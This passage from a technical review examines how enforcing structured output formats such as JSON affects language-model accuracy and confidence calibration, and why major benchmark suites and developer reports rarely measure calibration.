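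Some of their own data suggest simpler causes. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON but 23% when it also gave a schema. Software could not parse 60% of the model's JSON replies on these problems, so parse failures may explain most of the drop.

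In November 2024, .txt, the company that develops Outlines, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt objects that the prompts were unequal. One prompt for the JSON condition told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. Scoring was also more lenient for free text, because a second language model extracted the answers. On one set of Llama's free-text outputs, this method gave an accuracy of 57%, while a strict search pattern gave 35%. When Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on swapped objects.

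The company has a commercial interest in this result, but an independent test supports it for Llama 3 8B. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, obtained similar figures for that model, then tested GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini solved 95% of the swapped-object puzzles in free text and 90% under an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it solved 93% and 66%, respectively. Better prompts therefore removed most, but not all, of the loss that Tam and colleagues had found.

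### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Switching from free text to enforced JSON changes both the instruction in the prompt and the tokens the model can choose. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately on ten models, using four formats and tasks in mathematics, science and logic. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format.

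*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. An early result for Qwen was far worse, but only because the software had cut off the model's reasoning.

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't always lose this much accuracy. When Geng and colleagues tested it with a reasoning field before the answer, all four open engines raised its GSM8K score, from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* itself recommends comparing constrained and unconstrained accuracy on the exact model before enforcing a schema.

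In the comparison closest to their proof, Nguyen and colleagues had six Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters reason freely about the last-letter task. A larger model then extracted the answer from the same reasoning with and without constraints. Constraints raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points in every case. Some of the gain came from using facts about the task to exclude impossible answers.

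Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement between these results and those of Lee and colleagues, who wanted to measure reasoning apart from format. When a record was unreadable, they searched it for the answer, and for mathematics they used a language model as judge. A constraint therefore couldn't raise the score by repairing the format of an answer that would have been accepted anyway, though it could still lower the score by changing the answer. Nguyen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so their tests could show the benefit of a repair.

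*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another study, which used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This fits a pattern in which the average effect is small but a few combinations of model, task and engine do very badly. For example, enforcing JSON changed GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by less than 5 points on each of Lee and colleagues' three benchmarks, but enforcing XML, another data format, lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 59 points.

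### Small models: The Constraint Tax

Small models, which run on phones and cheap hardware, are more likely than large ones to break a format. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 generated problems each, covering arithmetic, letter puzzles, object tracking, logic and tool use. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other an engine enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

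| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid record | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing a schema instead of only requesting JSON lowers accuracy by 8.7 points if correct answers in malformed replies count. If only valid records count, the loss is 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The difference is clearest in arithmetic. When JSON was only requested, the models got 32.2% of the problems right, but only 3.3% were both right and in a usable form, compared with 5.3% under the schema. The loss in object tracking is real, since 98.7% of the requested records were already valid and accuracy still fell from 29.0% to 16.5% under the schema. The change in the type of error also matters, because a program that checks only the format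 won't detect a wrong answer in a valid record.

In one of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, once with a prompt that asked for JSON and once with an engine that enforced the schema. Every entry was valid in both conditions, but 91.5% had correct contents with the prompt and 48.0% with the enforced schema. Of the 104 incorrect entries under the enforced schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. One of them gave a 30-minute meeting a duration of 180 minutes.

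Blocking invalid tokens can't explain this drop. If a model's replies already fit the schema, an engine that permits every valid record has almost nothing to block and should leave the replies unchanged. The two conditions must have differed in some other way. The engine might have permitted only one field order or one kind of spacing, or the instructions might have been different. The prompt template that Ray prints doesn't list the field names, yet every reply to the request for JSON used the right ones, so the model must have received some further instruction.

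The 48.0% figure is therefore good evidence that switching on an engine can damage correct output without any visible failure, but weak evidence that constrained decoding does so in general. Ray also attributes the effect to the whole setup. SmolLM2 1.7B's accuracy changed with the software that served it, and in the main test this model gave more correct answers with the schema than without it.

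### Structural and semantic errors across model sizes

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found gains almost everywhere in models of similar sizes. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters performed 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or writing function calls. Each model did every task once without a constrained decoding engine, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar. Chavan scored schema validity separately from content (values and function calls). Both engines raised validity to 100% for every model.

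| | Valid without engine | Content score without engine | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 1-billion-parameter model with an engine that forces valid output did better than the 3-billion-parameter model without one. The gains came from preventing structural errors. Two models scored 0 on the entire receipt task because they wrote prices as text ("4.98" instead of 4.98). When the engine allowed only numbers there, their scores rose to 1.

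Semantic errors remained even when an engine forced valid output. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without an engine. The schema accepted a single call, so the engine let the list end there. Requiring two calls would have forced a second one, though not necessarily the right one. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls with XGrammar, but its email body was only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the content score for function calls checks that each required value is present, but not what it contains.

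Chavan concludes that the semantic gap depends on model size, but there is little evidence for this. With 14 tasks, each task contributes at most 0.071 to the overall score. Qwen3 0.6B's overall score was below 1 only because it scored 0.2 on the task with two calls.

### What explains the different results

Ray's problems mostly require reasoning, while many of Chavan's tasks require copying information from the prompt into the right fields. A schema with room only for the answer prevents the model from writing out its reasoning, but copying tasks need little of it. Ray tested this directly in a smaller experiment, with four models and 400 problems per condition.

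| | Correct answer in a valid record |
|---|---|
| JSON requested | 24.5% |
| Schema with an answer field only | 26.8% |
| Schema with a field for reasoning, then the answer | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then a schema | 40.7% |

Letting models reason before the constrained part therefore mattered more than whether the format was requested or enforced. Lee and colleagues likewise recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in a single run by applying the constraints only after the model writes a trigger token.

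*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains why a free draft helps. The distortion at each step is ln(1/α), where α is the total probability of the permitted tokens. In the example of the customer who wants a refund, the permitted categories have a total probability of 0.5, so the distortion is 0.69. If the model first writes that the message concerns billing, their total probability might rise to 0.99, which would reduce the distortion to 0.01.

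Model size explains less of the effect. Ray found that Qwen2.5 3B still lost 15.3 points under an answer-only schema, while SmolLM2, which is about half the size, gained. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B lost an average of 5.8 points when the prompt asked for a format, while the newer commercial models lost nothing. Those models' developers may have trained them more on structured output, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

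Schema complexity mainly affects whether a model produces a usable record. Tam, Kurt and Geng and their colleagues all used records with two fields to study reasoning, so their results don't show whether filling in hundreds of fields makes each answer worse. The CV schema in ExtractBench has only 31 fields, fewer than a tenth as many as the financial one, but every provider still rejected it. But on the smaller schemas that Singh and colleagues used, most errors were in the values.

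## How output format and confidence measurement affect each other

Measuring a model's stated confidence also tests whether the model follows the output format. For example, if a model that sorts a company's messages returns JSON that can't be parsed, both the category and the confidence are lost. Whoever runs the benchmark must then decide how to score the question, and that decision can affect the results more than the difference between two models does.

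### Scoring an unreadable reply

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. Its 90 readable replies have a mean Brier score of 0.12, and the other 10 are unreadable. Benchmarks have at least three ways of handling unreadable replies, and these give different overall scores for the same output.

| Treatment of the 10 failures | Score per failure | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | – | 0.120 |
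| Enter a random answer with 25% confidence | 0.1875 on average | 0.127 |
| Count them as wrong with 100% confidence | 1 | 0.208 |

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* leaves unreadable figures out of its ECE for stated confidence. It also excludes from its averages any combination of model, question set and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the figures were readable. With one prompt wording, Mistral 7B gave a readable figure for only 0.2% of the questions in a sentiment test. With three other wordings, the readable share ranged from 29% to 100% across the question sets. An average over all the wordings would have been 60% to 70%, hiding the near-total failure with the first wording.

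As with accuracy, leaving failures out favours models that fail on hard questions. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues enter a random answer with 25% confidence for each failure in ConfidenceBench, a four-option test. But a model that refused every question would then have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), which beats five of the fifteen models they tested. Even a perfectly calibrated model could gain by refusing, because if its chance of being right is p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is above 0.1875 whenever p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. For example, an honest answer at 50% confidence scores 0.25 on average.

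Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to doubt. Most refusals on ConfidenceBench were replies to questions about the exact words of books, and the models usually cited copyright. The convention treats these refusals as honest guesses.

How a benchmark scores unreadable answers can greatly change a model's ranking. GPT-5 Nano gave no readable answer in 18.7% of its replies, and its published Brier score of 0.133 puts it sixth among the fifteen models. If that score includes the random answers, as the paper's method requires, leaving the failures out would lower it to about 0.120. Counting every model's failures as wrong with full confidence would raise GPT-5 Nano's score to about 0.285 and move it to fourteenth place.

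Cook and Song count an unreadable label as wrong and replace an unreadable confidence with 100%. Under this rule, a model can't gain from breaking the format, except that a correct label with an unreadable confidence earns a perfect Brier score. The rule also gives a cautious model that writes unreadable JSON the same score as one that is confidently wrong. It probably made little difference to their results for the Gemma 4 models, whose format error rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.22%.

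For repeated sampling, however, the same study leaves failures out of the confidence calculation. If six of ten runs return "billing", two return "account" and two are unreadable, the confidence in "billing" is 6/8 = 0.75. Dividing by all ten runs would give 0.6.

### Format errors that look like overconfidence

When a scoring program misses a correct answer, it marks the reply wrong, which can make the model look overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, under one prompt, five small models had to reason before choosing an option on the harder part of ARC. The scoring rule looked for the option's letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, and the average accuracy was 14.2%. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised it to 75.5%. A model with a well-calibrated average confidence of 75% would have looked overconfident by about 61 percentage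 points under the original rule.

Parse failures can also reverse a comparison between ways of obtaining confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages, with one prompt for token probabilities and another for stated confidence. The stated-confidence prompt produced more unreadable replies. It was less accurate when unreadable replies counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate on questions where the replies to both prompts were readable.

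The study measured calibration only on questions with two readable replies, and found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. This restriction keeps parse failures out of the comparison, but the excluded questions may not be typical.

### How blocking changes the confidence

Constrained decoding prevents most unreadable replies, but it also changes the probabilities that software may use to measure confidence, because it blocks some tokens and rescales the rest. Suppose a customer asks the company to delete all the data it holds about them. The probabilities below are invented.

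| Next text | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| privacy | 0.970 | 0 |
| account | 0.019 | 0.95 |
| the other four permitted categories | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.010 | 0 |

The sorter returns "account" with a confidence of 0.95, although the model gave that word a probability below 2%. The confidence is high only because the schema excludes "privacy" and the probabilities of the permitted categories are rescaled to sum to 1. Before rescaling, those categories had a total probability of 0.02, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls the feasible mass. The rescaled figure doesn't show this, so the company would have to record the feasible mass separately to notice that its list lacks a suitable category.

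*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constrained decoding consistently made the next-token probabilities in a service-recommendation system more concentrated, as measured by lower entropy. The paper describes this as reduced uncertainty, but removing options can concentrate the probabilities without giving the model any new evidence about the answer.

A low feasible mass is sometimes harmless. For example, the model might be likely to write "Account" with a capital letter, or to begin with "The category is". Rescaling then removes the effect of this difference in form, while the raw probability would make a good answer look doubtful.

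*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* calculated ECE with both the raw and the rescaled probability for 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of cases. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the rescaled one. Part of the average difference arose because the study's software used one rule to find the chosen letter and another to mark it. With a single rule, the average difference was 0.114, still large enough to change most comparisons between models.

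Software can also rescale probabilities at each token or only once, over complete valid answers. In the earlier example of the stolen account, rescaling at each token gave "account" a probability of 60%, while rescaling once gave it 13%. The difference was negligible in Cook and Song's tests on ordinary label sets, where both methods had the same average ECE.

Blocking doesn't always make an answer look more certain. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives the example of a model solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that has room only for the answer. The model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, with a probability of only 0.46, a useful warning that the answer might be wrong. When the model first wrote a draft without format constraints, it assigned the correct answer, 14, a probability of almost 1. But that probability may mostly reflect agreement with the draft, so a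 draft that ended in a wrong answer could produce the same certainty.

### A rigid format and missing reasoning

A format that leaves no room for reasoning can also affect confidence, even if it doesn't block any tokens. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) trained eleven versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. The models also had to answer questions that could be settled from data in the prompt, such as whether a displayed indicator was above a certain value. The training examples were synthetic, and most concerned dice, coins, jars and timers.

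One test prompt invited the model to reason first, while a stricter one required it to output only a decision and a probability inside answer tags. The table covers the questions the models could answer from the data.

| | Room for reasoning | Rigid format |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with reasoning, main version | 288 of 288 | 0 of 288 |
| Accuracy, range across versions | 88.9–98.6% | 46.3–77.8% |
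| Mean stated confidence | about 90% | 84.0% |
| Correct among the answers with that confidence | 95.8% | 57.2% |

Half of these questions had the answer "yes", so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Eight of the eleven versions scored between 46.3% and 57.1% under the rigid format. Their accuracy fell almost to chance, yet the stated confidence was only slightly lower. The figures of 84.0% and 57.2% come from 409 answers by the seven versions that shared the main training recipe.

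Aggarwal attributes part of this overconfidence to the training recipe. Every training example gave the probability of "yes" as either 90 or 10, so none showed moderate confidence. The models sometimes wrote 50, 60, 70 or 80, so they weren't simply copying the training values, but their figures stayed close to them. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of the format's effect than the 84.0% figure.

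The format may not explain the whole fall either, because the rigid prompt also offered a web search as a third option, and Aggarwal notes that the sets of cases differed between some of the evaluations. Another prompt used the same answer tags but asked for one sentence of reasoning at the end, too late to influence the decision. The main version still made no predictions on 40 unpredictable cases, so room to reason beforehand can't be the only thing that keeps the model from guessing. The late reasoning seemed to hurt the confidence figures, though. In one reply, the model stated a probability of 50 and then reasoned correctly to "yes".

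Unreadable replies also affected the study's measure of caution. Aggarwal counted them as replies without a prediction so that they would not inflate the rate of predictions. In a related test of larger models, Qwen3.7-plus made a prediction on only 16.7% of the unpredictable questions, but 52.8% of its replies were unreadable. It made a prediction in about 35% of the readable replies.

### Models that return only probabilities

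Some recent models avoid parse failures by producing no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes models that take a text and a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer. The company would send a customer's message and its five categories, and receive five probabilities that sum to 1. The best-known example of these models is Jev, which TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026 and runs on its own servers. Jev can choose among up to 255 options, rate something on an ordered scale, or give the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes".

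TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities with every answer. But Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, points out that the launch announcement uses larger models' predictions as its reference instead of correct answers, and reports no calibration measure. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) adds that any calibration Jev gains from training is on TypeSafe's training data and may not carry over to other texts. Independent tests with known answers are therefore better evidence.

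### Typedbench

*Typedbench* is the broadest of these tests. Its seven generators produce support tickets, tickets in four other languages, phishing emails, search passages, server logs, requests to check against a company policy, and chatbot messages that may be unsafe. Each generator computes the correct answers from a stated rule, so a model can't have memorised them.

In the hardest ticket question, the model must assign a priority from 0 to 4. A ticket gets 0 points for a question or feedback, 1 for a request, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. An angry customer and a gold or enterprise account each add 1 point. A ticket from an angry enterprise customer who wants to update their email address therefore has priority 3.

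Sharma and colleagues tested six checkpoints, or saved versions of models. One was Jev, two were versions of the small open classifier Laya, and three were versions of Kev, which uses Qwen3.5 language models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each of the nine suites tests a different property.

| Suite | Jev | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | underconfident on ticket and phishing questions | Kev underconfident; Laya mostly overconfident where it errs |
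| Rewording | priority accuracy from 71% to 95% | ranges of 7 to 18 points |
| More options, longer inputs | accurate with 255 options and with 30,000 tokens | larger Kev models accurate but slow; Laya fails before 100 options |
| Noise, missing options, changed base rates | loses at most 6 points to noise | Laya loses up to 31 points |
| Several questions at once | answers almost unchanged | almost unchanged, but slower |
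| Ordered ratings | rise with severity in all four test series | in one to three of the four |
| Negated questions | consistent on anger; loses 23 points on one phishing question | Laya largely ignores negation |
| Passing on uncertain answers | served as the stronger model | passing on a third of one Laya version's phishing answers closed half its gap to Jev |
| Cost of acting on probabilities | higher than taking the top answer on priority | lower for the weaker models, higher for Kev 9B |

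Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points across rewordings that all stated the same priority rule fairly, and misleading wordings lowered it further. The gap between the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Kev was only half as large as that 24-point range, so testing with one wording could easily give an inaccurate comparison of two models.

Nearly every model had a calibration error above the noise floor, the error that chance alone would produce, on nearly every question. On ticket priority, Jev's error was 2.2 times its floor, and the open models' errors were 1.3 to 3.3 times theirs. An error above its floor is likely to be real, but it can still be small. On the urgency of phishing emails, Jev got every answer right and had a smooth ECE of only 0.004, which was still 1.9 times its floor. On whether an email was phishing, its smooth ECE was 0.123, because it was right 98% of the time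 but its confidence was much lower than that.

Ordinary language models could still be poorly calibrated when software read their probabilities for the option letters. Gemma 4 31B answered 67% of the priority questions correctly but was strongly overconfident, with a calibration error 25 times its noise floor. Qwen3.5-9B was less accurate, at 52%, but its calibration error was 1.9 times its noise floor.

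Sharma and colleagues also removed the customer's account type from the tickets, which left two priority levels that fitted the text equally well. A calibrated model would have split its probability between them. Jev assigned its top level an average probability of 0.89, while the Kev models assigned theirs 0.28 to 0.51. Jev may have treated a missing account type as adding no extra point. That would be a reasonable reading of the rule, but the question did not include that instruction.

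A second test, whose results are harder to explain away, removed the correct category from the list. Jev's average confidence fell only from 0.99 on normal tickets to 0.89, while Kev 9B's fell from 0.91 to 0.43. When the list included "none of the above", Jev chose it only 56% of the time. A model can therefore give a valid answer with high confidence when the right answer isn't available, as in the example of the customer who wanted their data deleted.

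### The cost of acting on the probabilities

Calibrated probabilities should help software make decisions when some errors are worse than others. In *Typedbench*, the penalty is 2 points per level for rating a ticket too low and 1 point per level for rating it too high. Suppose a model gives priority 2 a probability of 0.6 and priority 3 a probability of 0.4. Choosing 2 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and choosing 3 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the software should choose 3.

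This reasoning fails if the model is underconfident. If priority 2 is in fact right in 90% of such cases, choosing it costs 0.2 on average and choosing priority 3 costs 0.9. The table gives the cost per 10,000 tickets of choosing the most probable answer and of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost.

| Model | Most probable answer | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
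| Kev 9B | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev 4B | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev 0.8B | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya, typed decisions | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya, English | 12,740 | 11,840 |

Using the probabilities more than doubled Jev's cost, mostly by changing answers that were already right. It clearly lowered the cost of the two smaller Kev models. Laya's cost also fell, but the reduction was within the margin of error once Sharma and colleagues accounted for tickets that came from the same template. Jev still had the lowest cost under either rule, so the added cost from using its probabilities did not outweigh its advantage in accuracy.

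In phishing detection, the penalty was 20 points for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, so software should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, and the rule flagged 498 of 500. Jev's penalty rose from 3,200 to 4,820, but the increase was not statistically significant, and in a larger test the loss came from a single email template.

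The three Kev models' costs fell sharply on the same emails, but this isn't evidence that their probabilities are good. Kev 9B's cost, for example, fell from 48,800 to 4,860, which is also the cost of flagging every email without consulting a model.

### Why tests of Jev disagree

Other tests found Jev overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, depending on the task. Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, had it sort 1,232 messages from bank customers into 77 categories. Its average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy was 79.5%. Answers with 100% confidence were right 97.5% of the time, but those with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0.

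Islam also cites Rafe and Das's audit of police crash reports, in which Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough, and a test with a fair die. In that test, Jev chose the face with one dot in all 400 trials, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time.

Calibration also depends on the type of question. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's probabilities well calibrated when it chose one option from a list and slightly too low on single yes-or-no questions. When Jev judged separately whether each of 28 emotions applied to a text, it said "yes" too readily. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compared Jev's probabilities with known ones and instead found choices from a list less well calibrated than yes-or-no answers and ratings.

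These results conflict less than they seem to. Jev is often underconfident when the text determines the answer, as with phishing emails, and overconfident when it doesn't, as with a die roll or a missing account type. Its confidence may respond too little to difficulty, as other models' confidence did in LifeEval. The tests differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Jev's probabilities still compare well with those of ordinary language models. Across five classification datasets, Cook and Song measured a Brier score of 0.134 for Jev, slightly better than any of the leading combinations of open model and method they compared it with. Jev's ECE was 0.086. Qwen 3.5 9B had a lower ECE but was less accurate.

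Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and found no sign that training a model to return probabilities directly makes it more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. In the most controlled comparison, researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write its answer and another to return probabilities. After a standard correction, both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.050. The way the software asked the question made more difference in a study of simulated populations. Jev was much better calibrated when it judged each option separately and the software rescaled the results than when it chose among all the options at once.

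## Why benchmark suites often leave these measures out

Developers' reports on new models almost never include calibration. Format adherence gets more attention, since two of the best-known leaderboards included IFEval, but neither tested whether a model's output fits a schema. Only some of the usual explanations for these gaps are based on stated reasons, and the rest are inferred from what developers and leaderboards publish.

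### Calibration in developers' reports

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. All nine releases came with results on dozens of benchmarks, but none with a calibration measure. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included one and showed how training on human feedback had affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

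A wider survey, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the same gap in its list of 29 documents that ten developers published after the GPT-4 report. Some give accuracy on factual tests such as SimpleQA, but none measures whether the model's confidence matches its correctness. Only four of the nine releases in the smaller review are on this list, so the two reviews draw on largely different documents.

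Hu and colleagues say their list covers every major release since GPT-4, but it ends with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. It omits OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), although both came out before their paper appeared in November 2026. The evidence is therefore strong for reports up to the first half of 2026, but it doesn't cover the current generation, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

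Some developers do publish a measure closely related to calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4.6 system card for its "net score", which adds a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. Anthropic still uses such a score, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

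The net score can reveal guessing that accuracy rewards, but it doesn't use confidence figures. If two models have the same net score, one could give its wrong answers a confidence of 0.5 and the other 0.99, and only a calibration measure would show the difference.

### What the best-known leaderboards measure

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks to see whether they give models any credit for admitting uncertainty. They took the benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as these stood in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), each cover a single benchmark.

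| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions in many subjects | HELM and Open LLM | none |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | HELM and Open LLM | none |
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check | HELM and Open LLM | none intended |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | HELM | none |
| WildBench | requests from real users | HELM | minimal |
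| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks with fixed answers | Open LLM | none |
| MATH, level 5 | competition mathematics | Open LLM | none |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | none |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | its own | none |
| HLE | 2,500 expert-level questions | its own | none |

Even WildBench may score a false answer higher than an honest abstention. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe "I don't know".

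Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, but this matters little for the survey because the scoring rules they describe are public. Their choice of leaderboards matters more. HELM also has a safety leaderboard, which includes a test of social bias where "I don't know" is often the right answer. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The survey therefore shows what the most prominent leaderboards reward, but some less prominent ones reward caution.

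Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the only one of the ten benchmarks for which Kalai and colleagues mention a calibration measure. This measure is reported alongside the accuracy score and does not affect it.

The same table shows that both combined leaderboards covered format only in part. Both included IFEval, but its JSON instruction doesn't test whether a reply fits a schema, and neither leaderboard included a test that does.

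### HELM's change of measures

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmark suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Its first version, in 2022, measured calibration alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

HELM has since grown to hundreds of evaluations, which CRFM summarises in smaller leaderboards. The first one it lists, HELM Capabilities, compared 22 models in 2025 on the five tests in the table above, one for each capability. CRFM chose each test based on whether the best models had already saturated it, how recent it was, and its quality, including how widely other researchers used it. These criteria determine which questions the models answer, so they don't explain why a leaderboard would stop measuring the confidence of the answers.

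Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), the announcement of a later leaderboard, compares models by their mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks. It doesn't mention calibration or explain its absence. The benchmarks would have suited a calibration test, since most have definite right answers and CRFM sampled up to 1,000 questions from each subset. At that size, the noise floor of the expected calibration error (ECE) is low enough to reveal all but small calibration errors.

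### Obstacles to measuring confidence

Many companies hide their models' token probabilities, so outsiders lack the confidence measure that is easiest to obtain. This could explain why leaderboards that compare closed and open models omit calibration, as HELM Arabic does with GPT-5.1 and Llama 4. A column based on token probabilities would be empty for some of the most important models. This explanation is an inference, however, and it does not apply to developers' own reports, because a company can read its own model's probabilities. Six of the nine releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed also had open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can read the probabilities, yet the reports on those releases omitted calibration too.

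Free-text answers are a better documented obstacle. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want more calibration testing, as do Hu and colleagues, but all of them accept that there is no agreed definition of confidence or correctness for long answers. Suppose a model writes a short biography with five factual claims, each with a 90% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, all five claims are correct only 59% of the time. A confidence of 90% would be well calibrated for each claim but far too high for the whole biography.

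Hu and colleagues suggest splitting long answers into claims and grouping differently worded answers by meaning, but they note that these steps can introduce errors. Agents pose another problem because they make many decisions before anyone can judge the result. For now, Hu and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's confidence with the success of the whole task, and leave the calibration of its intermediate decisions to further research.

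The difficulty with free text explains the omission from tests such as WildBench, but not from GPQA or MMLU-Pro, where every question has one right option. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, most of the benchmarks in the nine reports use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, and standard calibration measures work for all of these formats.

Cost may be another obstacle, though this is also an inference. Repeated sampling often takes ten runs per question. In their open-rubric experiment, Kalai and colleagues collected two answers to each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions from each of four leading models under each of five sets of instructions, or about 173,000 answers. The experiment cost $2,779, including the calls that judged the answers, or about 1.6 cents per answer. At that rate, ten answers to every SimpleQA question would cost about $700 per model.

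This is a small sum for a company that trains leading models, though it could be a burden for a university that tests dozens of them on many benchmarks. Long agent tasks cost much more per run. But measuring calibration doesn't require repeated sampling, since evaluators can prompt a model for a confidence estimate that takes only a few extra tokens. Some evaluators also pay for repeated runs. Artificial Analysis, for example, specified five attempts at each IFBench prompt. Cost can therefore explain why a suite avoids repeated sampling, but not why it has no confidence figure at all.

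HLE provides a test of all three obstacles, because its standard prompt asks for a confidence figure and its questions have reference answers. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included an HLE result, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration measure in Google's report on Gemini 2.5. Scale Labs published a calibration error for the same model on its HLE leaderboard. If Google used the standard prompt, it already had the data to calculate the calibration error.

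### Rankings, accuracy and habit

Leaderboards reflect the pressure to produce a single ranking number. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six tests, and HELM Arabic averages seven. Kalai and colleagues attribute HELM's reliance on small leaderboards to limits on cost and attention, though this is their explanation, not CRFM's.

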